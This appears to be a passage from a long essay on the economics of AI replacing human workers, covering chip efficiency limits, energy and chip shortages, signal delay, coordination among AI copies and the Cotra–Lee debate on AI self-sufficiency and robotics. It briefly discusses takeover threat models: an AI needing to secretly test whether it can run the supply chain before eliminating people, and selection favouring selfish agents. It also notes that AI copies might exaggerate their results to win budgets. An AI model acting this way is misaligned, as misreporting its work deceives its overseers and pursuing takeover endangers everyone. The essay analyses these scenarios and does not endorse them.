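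Present chip technology will reach its efficiency limit much sooner. Ho and colleagues estimated this limit for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all current processors. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to hold its state reliably against random heat, and each operation switches at least 30 transistors and perhaps as many as 3,000. The chip must also charge the wires between them, which takes energy that depends on the length of the wires and the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues sampled many times from a range of values for each quantity. They estimated that CMOS could become about 200 times more efficient than an H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

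The table applies these limits to the expensive end of Carlsmith's main range, where replacing a person takes 10¹⁷ operations a second.

| Technology | Improvement on an H100 | Electricity for one human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | $7 |
| CMOS at its estimated limit | about 200 | 3.4 cents |
| Landauer's limit with today's multiplier designs | about 350,000 | 0.002 cents |

CMOS can therefore improve enough to bring the electricity cost well below the $1.20 crossover, even at the high end. The CMOS limit would prevent this only if replacing a person took more than about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10²¹, electricity alone would cost about $340 an hour with the best possible CMOS chips, and people would remain cheaper unless engineers moved to another technology or found better algorithms.

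*Brain Efficiency* estimates that chips have less room to improve. It puts them within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limits and argues that the brain is already close to its own. If chips improve only tenfold, a machine that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second would draw 70 watts, several times as much as the brain but less than the body that the brain depends on. AI could therefore use less energy than a person even if it never matched the brain's efficiency.

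A reversible computer could avoid both the CMOS limit and Landauer's limit. It keeps enough information to run its steps backwards, so it can avoid most erasures. Carlsmith notes that in theory such a machine could do arbitrarily complicated computations with very few erasures. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate because engineers would have to redesign the hardware substantially.

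The ultimate physical limits on computing are too remote to have much effect on when the crossover happens. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, if all its mass were converted to energy for computing. That is more than 10³⁵ times what an H100 does, while the high end of Carlsmith's main range would require a 63-fold fall in price. Employers would have ample reason to replace people long before computers came near Lloyd's limit. The limit matters for how large an AI economy could eventually grow.

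### Shortages of chips and power

In 2026 chips are a tighter constraint than physics. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 puts AI chips at the equivalent of 20 million H100s. If matching one person takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, those chips could replace about 88 million full-time workers, because chips can run around the clock. They could replace fewer than 900,000 if it takes 10¹⁷, and almost 9 billion, more than the number of people alive, if it takes 10¹³.

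Making more chips requires advanced factories, which take years to build, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Few companies can make either. A shortage of factory capacity or memory raises the price of AI work and barely affects the price of food, so it can delay the crossover until construction catches up with demand. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the shortage wouldn't have to be severe. If it raised the price of an H100-hour from 75 cents to $1.50, replacing a person would cost more than the $1.20 it takes to support and deal with one. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the price would have to rise 160-fold.

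Electricity is different because people need it too. Replacing a billion full-time workers at 10¹⁵ operations a second each would take about 230 million H100s, which would draw 160 gigawatts. The world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, so this new demand would be large but not impossible to meet. At 10¹⁷ operations a second each, the work would take 16 terawatts, more than three times the world's output, and the power supply would hold back automation until chips became more efficient. If CMOS chips reached their estimated efficiency limit, the same work would need only about 80 gigawatts.

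A rise in the price of power might even bring the crossover nearer. Electricity makes up only about 9% of the cost of an H100-hour, so doubling its price would raise that cost from 75 to 82 cents. Human work also depends on energy, for farms, fertiliser plants, lorries and heating. If energy accounts for more than 9% of the cost of supporting and dealing with a worker, doubling all energy prices would make human work more expensive relative to AI work. If chips cost a tenth as much, electricity would be half the cost of running them, and a rise in its price would affect AI more. But at Carlsmith's central estimate, an hour of AI work would then cost 14 cents, and doubling the price of electricity would raise that to only 21 cents.

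Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of energy and land, which would ease such shortages for everyone. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, is less confident. He suggests that energy costs could decide whether firms use people or machines for jobs that don't require great physical or mental ability, and that firms might sometimes choose people. Human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while most machines use minerals that are becoming scarcer. Recovering those minerals after they scatter into the environment takes enormous amounts of energy.

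Pueyo has found a limit that could favour people, because a mineral shortage would raise the cost of AI work more than that of human work. The size of this advantage depends on how much of each mineral a chip needs and how well firms recycle old chips. His comparison also has to include the 105 kilowatts of sunlight falling on the land that feeds one person, whose body uses 100 watts. If that land could power 30 chips of 700 watts each, a firm might accept a good deal of expensive recycling to use chips instead of a person.

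## Delay, experiments and coordination among distributed copies

Even if AI copies cost nothing to run, a signal would still take at least three minutes to reach Mars, and wheat would take months to ripen. Because of such limits, a superintelligence couldn't be everywhere or know everything. It may therefore always need trading partners, as some people infer, but those partners could be other AIs rather than humans.

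### Signal delay

Information cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300,000 kilometres a second in empty space and is about a third slower in optical fibre. A 3-gigahertz processor runs 3 billion cycles a second, so light travels 10 centimetres in one cycle.

| Route | Shortest one-way time | Processor cycles in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Across a chip (3 cm) | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.3 |
| Across a data centre (300 m of fibre) | 1.5 microseconds | 4,500 |
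| Halfway round the Earth (20,000 km of fibre) | 100 milliseconds | 300 million |
| To Mars at its closest | 3.1 minutes | 560 billion |
| To Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 4 trillion |

Real signals take longer, because they travel through a chip's wires more slowly than light and switches add delays. The Mars times follow from the distances in NASA's *Space Communications*, 35 million and 250 million miles, although NASA gives the delays as about 4 and 24 minutes.

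Delay already affects how companies build data centres. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck" and describes a two-storey building that keeps the cables between racks of AI chips short. But Microsoft also links this site, near Atlanta, to one in Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 kilometres or 5 milliseconds away by fibre. Chips that exchange results constantly have to sit close together, but work that needs less communication can be spread across a continent.

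The faster an AI thinks, the longer a given delay is for it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei imagines AI that works at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times human speed, waiting for a reply from the other side of the Earth would be like a 20-second wait for a person, and waiting for one from Mars would be like a wait of ten hours to three days.

Distant machines therefore have to make quick decisions themselves. In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Anthropic's Claude models to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the delay makes it impossible to steer a rover from Earth in real time, so the team sent a list of waypoints in advance. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that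 the rover then chose its own path from several options. The second drive covered 246 metres in two and a half hours. If the rover had stopped every metre to wait for instructions, the delays would have added up to more than four days at Mars's average distance from Earth.

On Earth, delay gives people much less of an advantage. A person takes about 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, which is long enough for a signal to go halfway round the world and back. A machine that must react within a millisecond needs its controller within about 100 kilometres, but a person would be too slow to control it.

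Local decisions can also conflict. Suppose two copies on different continents sell from the same stock, and the link between them fails when one item is left. They may sell it twice if both keep selling, but they turn customers away if they wait for the link. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) relates this to Brewer's theorem about distributed systems, which implies that when a network splits, its parts can't guarantee both consistent records and an answer to every request. More intelligence might help each copy guess what the other will do, but neither can know what has just happened on the other side.

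As copies spread farther apart, it becomes less clear that they form one mind. *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (2018) calculates that a network the size of the Earth could keep a common rhythm of about one cycle a second, while one spread over an asteroid belt would have delays of several seconds or more. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) treats delay as a major factor in whether a hypothetical swarm of computers around a black hole would be one intelligence or a loose federation.

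### Experiments and construction

Amodei also argues that the outside world limits how fast even a very intelligent system can learn. Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and studies of people years or decades. Many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

Running more trials at once shortens some of these delays. Suppose a drug trial needs 1,000 patient-years of observation. With 100 patients it takes ten years, and with 12,000 it takes a month. But if a side effect appears only after five years, extra patients won't reveal it sooner, so researchers would have to find an early sign that predicts it.

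The same is true of experiments done in sequence. A laboratory that has to choose between two settings at each of ten stages could test all 1,024 combinations at once instead of waiting for each result. A wheat breeder can't do this, because each crop grows from the seeds of the last. If each crop takes four months, ten generations take 40 months, no matter how many fields he has. Builders can make walls in a factory while others dig the foundations, but the roof has to wait for the walls. Someone who knows more chemistry can shorten some waits, since heat and additives make concrete harden faster and a catalyst can speed up a reaction.

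Simulation can replace an experiment if the AI knows the relevant laws and facts and can do the calculation. Amodei's example of missing facts is particle physics, where physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, six of them spent on experiments. Instant thinking would cut the total to six years. If simulation also removed two-thirds of the experimental time, two years would remain.

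Even so, Amodei thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of his essay, one participant doubts that anyone can be confident the bottlenecks Amodei describes are fixed, given how much more thought AI could put into getting round them.

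Slow physical processes make human slowness matter less, though they don't by themselves make people better partners, since wheat grows no faster for a human farmer. An eight-hour wait for a person takes up most of a process that otherwise takes minutes, but only 0.3% of a four-month growing season. People may therefore keep doing some steps in farming and construction for longer than in software, provided their work is still cheap enough.

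### Limits of prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Amodei mentions the three-body problem, predicting how three objects move under one another's gravity. Suppose the error in a forecast for three stars doubles every ten years, and the forecast is useless once it is off by a million kilometres. If astronomers know the starting positions to within a kilometre, they can predict the next 200 years. An AI that measured the positions a thousand times more precisely would gain only another 100 years. Each further century would require another thousandfold improvement.

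Other problems can be solved by calculation in principle, but the calculation takes too long. Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* gives the examples of scheduling and planning, where the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A round trip through 10 towns, for example, has about 180,000 possible routes, and one through 20 towns has about 6 × 10¹⁶. Known methods that are guaranteed to find the shortest route need at least twice as much work for each extra town in the worst case, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more towns. Most computer scientists believe that no method could avoid this kind of growth, though nobody has proved it.

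But the driver rarely needs the shortest route. Ordinary software finds very good routes through thousands of towns, and a superintelligence would presumably find better ones.

These limits apply to people as well as AI, so AI could be hardly any better than people at long-range forecasting, which might give people a comparative advantage in it. But the compute for an equally good forecast might cost a fraction of a cent, and that cost would still cap what people could earn for theirs.

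### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Chaos and computational hardness are examples of a more general worry that extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller benefits. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. He thinks the gains could be large but also states the opposing case.

That case starts from the fact that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. An AI that puts work *w* into improving itself might then gain only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the gain is 6.908. Reinvesting it gives log(1,006.908), or 6.915, and after that the gain hardly changes. In this scenario, millions of copies of a genius like John von Neumann would achieve little more than one, and people would be cheaper than AI for most skilled work.

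Yudkowsky uses evolution to argue the other side. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence don't seem to have required exponentially more effort. An AI could also use its discoveries to make its own brain bigger or faster, which people have never been able to do. The evolutionary evidence is thin, as he admits when he calls his summary "incredibly oversimplified".

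Later writers disagree about how far AI progress will be limited by diminishing returns. *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?*, a sceptical forum post, illustrates such returns with accuracy rising from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%. Each step halves the remaining errors, so each adds less accuracy than the one before. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* argues that an IQ of 3,000 may be physically impossible for similar reasons. By contrast, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI research done by AI could outpace diminishing returns and produce dramatically better systems within months, even on a fixed amount of hardware. It identifies two obstacles, the compute needed for experiments and the months needed to train each new system, but argues that there are plausible ways round both.

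The answer depends partly on whether one measures an AI's accuracy on each step or the best length for an AI chain. Raising the accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the best length about ten times as long.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* accepts that AI progress will eventually level off, possibly long before it reaches physical limits. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) says we have little reason to assume those limits are far beyond human intelligence, but also no reason to think people are near them. In a footnote that readers discuss in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter, but he expects other factors, such as the speed of experiments, to limit what that intelligence achieves.

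Human wages depend more on how cheaply AI can match people than on how far it can surpass them. An AI that levelled off just above the best human workers and cost 75 cents an hour would still replace most workers. Diminishing returns would protect people if they made reaching human level very expensive, as in the case where copies of von Neumann aren't worth building.

### One planner or many copies

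The claim that a superintelligence would do every step itself could mean that one system plans everything or that many copies each do a part. The delays above rule out a single planner making every decision in real time. Whether the copies would belong to one organisation or trade with each other is a question about firms.

The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets work well. He answered that buying from others involves transaction costs, so a firm does some work itself and grows until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it outside.

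Cheaper coordination doesn't necessarily lead to larger firms, because AI can reduce the cost of dealing with suppliers as well as the cost of coordinating work inside the firm. IMD, a business school, points out that AI agents can find suppliers, negotiate, draft contracts and monitor deliveries. Suppose an AI firm could make a part for $100 or buy it from a specialist for $95. If coordinating the work inside and dealing with the supplier each cost $20, the firm buys the part for a total of $115 instead of making it for $120. If AI reduces only the internal cost, to $1, the firm makes the part for $101. If AI reduces both costs to $1, the firm buys the part for $96.

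In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel expects the cost of coordinating within a firm to fall further. A firm could copy its best employee, or a whole team that works well together, with all their skills. The copies would share the firm's goals, so managers wouldn't have to worry about them pursuing their own interests. A central AI would keep sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learned, and the copies could exchange their internal representations directly, with almost no misunderstanding.

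Today's networks could carry much of this. A model with a trillion stored numbers, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending it over one of the 800-gigabit-per-second links between chips in Microsoft's data centre would take ten seconds.

Using all that knowledge is harder. Suppose a million copies each write down what they learn, and each can read a thousand times faster than it writes. A copy that did nothing but read would take in only 0.1% of what the others wrote. Training one model on all the copies' experience would compress the material, but the copies would keep learning new things during training.

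The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point about central planning in 1945. He argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and that no planner can collect it all. Prices let people act on this knowledge without collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere economise without knowing why.

Copies with the same goal could use prices without a market. Suppose a firm has ten lorries, and copies in three cities each want five. An extra lorry is worth $900 in the first city, $600 in the second and $200 in the third. If a central planner announces an internal price of $400, the first two copies take all the lorries and the third waits. The planner doesn't need to know what the lorries will carry, and the copies have no reason to exaggerate their needs. Hayek's argument therefore supports decentralised decisions more strongly than it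 supports separate owners.

Copies of a superintelligence might not keep the same goals. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects companies to adapt AI agents to different tasks, with different goals and constraints. The more successful versions would spread, and he argues that selection would favour selfish ones. Software can change much faster than living things, so many generations could pass in a short time.

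Dwarkesh suggests that a firm might give more money and compute to the departments that perform best. This could create the selection that Hendrycks worries about, because a copy whose budget depended on its results would benefit from exaggerating them. Both accounts are speculative. Dwarkesh is only 25% sure that his account roughly describes how such firms would work, and Hendrycks illustrates his with a fictional story.

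Even Dwarkesh doesn't think one firm must take over the whole economy. A firm's internal plans can drift from what customers want, and market profits and losses reveal this. He also expects firms to guard their data. A carmaker could copy engineers as good as a rival's and still lack the rival's millions of hours of driving records.

### When the partner would be a person

So trade could well survive among AIs, and it wouldn't need to include humans. Under Ricardo's theorem, identical copies on identical hardware have no comparative advantage over each other, because they give up the same amount of one good to make another. Copies with different training, data or machines do have one, so they can gain from trade for the same reason Freedonia and Sylvania can.

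For an AI to choose a human partner, several other things have to be true:

- A person can do the work well enough and in the time available.
- Supporting the person and dealing with them costs less than putting a copy, and a robot if necessary, in the same place.
- No other AI firm offers the same service for less.
- The AI's owner, or the AI itself, pays for the work instead of taking what it wants.

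The places where communication delay makes a local decision-maker most valuable are among the worst places to employ a human. On Mars, a person would need air, water, food and a way home, while a computer would need power and protection from the cold and radiation, so the computer would probably be the better choice. People are much cheaper to support on Earth, but the delay there is too short to matter for most work.

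People have a better chance of being hired where there is too little work to keep a machine busy. Suppose a village needs someone to inspect a bridge once a month. A villager would do it for $20, while keeping a robot there would cost $500 a month, so the villager gets the job. But if the robot could do 25 such jobs a month, it would cost no more than the villagers, and with 50 jobs it would cost half as much. Several villages could also save money by sharing one robot, if it could travel between them at little cost.

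The villager may also know something the AI doesn't, such as which road floods first in spring. An AI firm might pay for this, but no more than it would cost to find out with a sensor. Once one copy knows, it can tell all the others. To earn a regular income from local knowledge, a person has to keep learning things that would cost the AI more to discover than to buy.

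## Running the whole supply chain without people

An AI firm that buys everything from other AI firms still depends on people if they mine the ore or repair the power lines further up the supply chain. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR described what it would take to end that dependence. She calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. The AIs would need mines, chip factories, power plants and data centres, and robots to run, repair and extend them.

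Even if AIs knew how to do all the work, the power might fail before they had built robots to take over if people still ran every power plant on the day they disappeared. Cotra expects companies to hand the work over quickly once AI can do it, since the AI industry is lightly regulated and eager to automate itself. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would add more than a couple of years. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

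Cotra debated this forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (*Asterisk*, 2026). Lee thinks her date is far too early. He puts the chance that AI becomes self-sufficient within twenty years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never does at 10 to 20%. His median estimate is fifty years.

### From quartz to data centre

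An AI chip starts as quartz. Refiners turn the quartz into pure silicon, wafer makers slice it into discs, and chip factories use light to print circuits on them. Lorries and aircraft carry the chips to a data centre, which needs electricity around the clock. AI Impacts, a research group, argues in a post that an AI that killed everyone today would doom itself, because people do essential work throughout this supply chain. The table lists examples from the post and from Lee.

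| Stage | What people still do | Who gives the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Stay on site for the small part of the job that machines can't do | Lee |
| Chip-making | Keep particular machines running, with settings and remedies learned on the job | Lee, AI Impacts |
| Transport | Unload lorries, even self-driving ones, and carry parts to robots | Lee |
| Network cables | Climb poles and move through crawl spaces to connect fibre | Lee |
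| Power | Run the plants, and make replacement parts | AI Impacts |

The work never finishes because chips have to be replaced. AI Impacts estimates that a graphics chip lasts about five to seven years. If chips last six years, keeping the equivalent of 20 million H100s running takes about 3.3 million new ones a year, or about 9,000 a day. Only a few companies can do each step of making advanced chips, and they are in different parts of the world.

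Robots already do some of these jobs. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) shows mobile robots carrying materials around a semiconductor plant in Switzerland, a mobile factory that installs the moving frames for solar panels, and robots from the Japanese maker Yaskawa assembling other robots. But the world's factories have only one industrial robot for every 66 employees. South Korea, the most automated country, has one for every nine.

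Nobody seems to have counted how many people the whole chain needs. Cotra would like a researcher to map it and track the number over time. She guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems.

### Able to do without people, or better off without them

An AI economy could survive without people even if hiring them were still cheaper. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds that distinguish being able to do without people from being more productive without them. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when machines could produce something there without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow the industry more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when the industry would become more productive if the people left.

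A mine that produces 1,000 tonnes a day with human workers would produce nothing without them today. At adequacy, it might produce 10 tonnes a day without them. At supremacy, it would produce more than 1,000 tonnes a day without them for the same money, because feeding and supervising people would cost more than their work added.

To be self-sufficient, an AI economy must perform every step adequately and produce enough spare output to grow. The crossover, where a person's work no longer pays for his subsistence and the cost of dealing with him, comes with supremacy. Before the crossover, a person who will mend a pump for $20 gets the job over a robot that can do it for $50, even though the AI economy would survive without him. Conversely, in a long chain, a firm might save money by removing people from 99 of 100 steps and still be unable to produce anything without a person at the remaining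 step.

### Hands and control software

Humanoid robots have done little useful work so far. Cotra suspects the main weakness is the software that controls them, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars. Lee thinks their bodies are a problem too. Picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and he thinks no robot on sale handles objects nearly as well as a person. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, recalls the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the data to train a robot's touch because they don't have sensors to record what a human hand feels.

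Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, takes Cotra's side in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with a crude gripper, better control software could do a lot with the hardware we have.

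This suggests testing whether a robot could do a job by having a skilled worker operate it remotely. If the worker can do the job that way, the missing part is software. Binder's examples pass this test, but they come from places where a person couldn't be present and cost mattered less, so they are weak evidence that a robot could do ordinary jobs cheaply or for years on end.

Manufacturers are working on robot hands. AgiLink, a spin-off from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, has made more than 15,000, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*, and its newest model is supposedly the first with touch sensors over its whole surface. We would learn more from an independent test of how well such a hand works and how long it lasts than from the number made.

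How customers use humanoids is better evidence. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses and logistics 5%, about 4,000 robots together, while more than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 and put industrial and commercial uses above 70%, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Both firms could be right if "commercial" includes robots that perform in theme parks or greet customers. In Counterpoint's third-quarter data, reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage. So companies are shipping humanoids well before the robots do much useful work, which fits Cotra's explanation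 and Lee's equally well.

### Durability and repair

Lee also objects that today's robots wear out. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week has to go back to the factory, and he doesn't think anyone would find that worth paying for.

Binder supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot would then pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. The next table spreads the same $30,000 over different working lives and leaves out repairs, electricity and compute.

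| Robot lasts | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|
| 1 week | $179 |
| 6 weeks | $30 |
| 1 year | $3.42 |
| 5 years | 68 cents |

A robot that lasts a few months could replace a well-paid worker. A robot would have to last almost three years to undercut someone like the inspector in the earlier example, whose subsistence and transaction costs come to $1.20 an hour. Durability therefore matters most for the poorest workers' jobs, which robots might take last.

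The robot manufacturer AgiBot, which had built 20,000 robots by September 2026, says in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that making a working prototype, designing for mass production and setting up long-term maintenance are entirely different challenges.

Lee also points to the slow spread of Starship's sidewalk delivery robots. In about 2020 he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked and needed no breakthrough, but six years later they are still not everywhere. He suspects this is because profits are thin and people have to maintain the robots. Collier replies that automating chip factories would be much more profitable, and Cotra expects the chip shortage to push companies to do it. The delivery robots show that automation can take longer than expected, but they are a poor guide to how hard people will try when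 one factory's output limits a whole industry.

### Unwritten know-how

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody wrote down, such as which settings stop a certain machine from causing a certain fault. AI Impacts makes the same point about engineers who learn by apprenticeship, and adds that other organisations have found these engineers' expertise hard to copy.

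Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because replacing the people who hold it is profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The limits on experiments would slow that process, though an AI that ran many trials at once should still need less time than Lee's survivors.

Toyota is trying the first approach. Workers on some of its lines wear attachments shaped like the fingers of a wheeled robot called ELEY and repeat a task until the robot has learned it, according to Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak*. In one trial, ELEY practised folding a T-shirt 1,500 times in two weeks and became almost faultless. Toyota has about 18,000 master craftsmen and wants robots to pass on production skills to new employees. Diagnosing a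 faulty lithography machine is very different from folding a T-shirt, because the skill lies in dealing with problems that seldom occur, and two weeks of practice might include no examples of them.

AI Impacts argues in a post that an AI couldn't safely get rid of people until it had tested whether it could run the whole supply chain, and that people would notice if it started making chips by itself. A reader objected that the post overstates the difficulties because it doesn't look for ways around them. The AI also might not need a secret test, since if chip companies automate their factories to save money, they will do the testing themselves in public.

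### How many doublings?

Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies. Lee talks of 100 million to a billion. Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If *N* is the number of robots needed and each lasts one year, annual output must double

log₂(*N* / 50,000)

times to keep them all running.

| Robots needed | Doublings | Date if output doubles every year | Date if it doubles every three years |
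|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6.6 | 2033 | 2046 |
| 100 million | 11.0 | 2037 | 2059 |
| 1 billion | 14.3 | 2040 | 2069 |

Both rates have some basis. IDC (2026) forecasts 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, which would mean a doubling about every 14 months, and Fortune (2026) cites a forecast of more than a million a year by the early 2030s. The slower rate comes from industrial robots, which are already profitable to use. China's stock of them doubled from one million to two million between 2021 and 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The worldwide stock is growing more slowly. It rose by 9% in 2025, to 5 million, and would take eight years to double at that pace.

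The growth rate matters more than the number of robots. If output doubled every year, even Lee's 100 million robots would exist by 2037, close to Cotra's date. If it doubled every three years, Cotra's 5 million would take until 2046. The dates also depend on how long the robots last. If they lasted only a week, output would have to be about 52 times higher, which would take 5.7 more doublings. If they lasted ten years, the dates would be one year earlier at the faster growth rate and about six years earlier at the slower one.

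Lee isn't especially pessimistic about how fast the number of robots could grow, though. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion robots. His median estimate for the whole process is 50 years, so he must expect the prototype, or the AI to run it, to take 30 or 40 years. Rising shipments of robots that dance and greet visitors are weak evidence about how long that will take. Lee agrees that a rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoids would show he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

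### An industrial explosion

Binder expects much faster growth once AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, which he thinks would include controlling robots. He uses the American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion figures on each industry's buildings and equipment. He calculates that if robots supplied all the labour and the economy put its whole output into growth, physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for the time it takes to build factories.

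The economy doesn't grow like that today because new factories would have no workers. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could make their own workers, each year's output could go into more factories. If an economy could double every year by reinvesting everything, then reinvesting half would make it grow by about 50% a year and double every 20 months.

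The first doublings would be slower. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. More people might work in factories during this boom, because machinery and construction workers would be in short supply. Human workers could therefore be in great demand shortly before production could continue without them.

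Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at profits. It estimates that a $100,000 humanoid with capable AI would earn a 200% annual return and pay for itself in less than six months, so reinvested earnings alone could double the number of robots within months. But this return depends on the price of the robot's work. If competition among robots cut its annual earnings from $200,000 to $20,000, it would take five years to pay for itself instead of six months. Binder avoids this problem because he counts physical goods instead of money.

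Binder's calculation doesn't settle the dispute with Lee, because it assumes robots that can do the work. It does show that the robots needn't be cheap, since robots and chips would be such a small share of total output that making them ten times as expensive would barely slow growth. He also finds no shortage of minerals, though an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

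Binder argues that if people had to keep one task in every 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people who lost their jobs could move to the remaining tasks. At one doubling a year, that would take just over four years. The argument holds if anyone can learn those tasks. If the remaining work is repairing lithography machines, unemployed drivers won't help much, and growth could stall much earlier.

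### Routes that avoid humanoids

Lee expects specialised machines to do most of the work, because a robot fixed to the floor is cheaper and more durable than one that walks. He thinks they will automate 95 to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. Toyota's plans fit this. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reports that the company may need around 400,000 robots from 2028, most of which would be conventional industrial equipment, and that it hasn't approved a budget. Ekonomim describes all 400,000 as humanoids, which seems to be a mistake, since companies worldwide bought only about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025.

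Lee thinks special-purpose machines will leave gaps that only people can fill, so he watches humanoid robot production for signs that the gaps are closing. Cotra would count any machine that takes over human tasks in the supply chain as such a sign. Binder thinks engineers could remove many of the gaps by redesigning the work, for example by mounting a tool on a robot arm so that no hand has to grip it.

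More strangely, AI might skip robots and design tiny machines that reproduce like living things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that duckweeds, a family of floating plants, can double their mass in less than two days. At that rate, the 14.3 doublings between present output and a billion robots would take about a month. But duckweed doesn't mine quartz or make chips, and nobody has built a machine that can do those things and also copy itself. Cotra thinks this route could even come first. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find something, but thinks the new technology might take decades.

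### People with cameras and earpieces

AI might take over all the thinking long before it becomes self-sufficient. Cotra asks Lee about an intermediate stage in which people wear cameras and earpieces, and AI tells them what to do. They would do the physical work and need no training. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

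Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people a mostly automated supply chain would need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do nearly all the physical work, with only thousands of people to fill the gaps. Lee's figure is tens of millions, though he later says he doesn't know whether it would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. His main argument is that people are needed in many different places. For example, a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile, even if robots do 99% of the work there.

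Suppose 20,000 mines, power stations, ports and factories each need one person on hand at all times. Covering a 168-hour week with people who work 40 hours each takes 4.2 people per site, or 84,000 in total, even if each has only ten minutes' real work a day. To manage with a few thousand people, the AI economy would have to concentrate its work at about a thousand sites or let faults wait for a travelling repairer. An economy that made only chips, robots and power could run on far fewer sites than one that supplied eight billion consumers. This may explain part of the disagreement, since Lee counts the many products of a modern civilisation and Cotra considers only what the AIs need.

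AI might not rely on human labour for long. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI which outperforms the best human experts at all remote work will probably exist in the early 2030s. It could then direct people to build the robots that would replace them, and might be running its own chip production within a year or two.

### The bargaining power of the last workers

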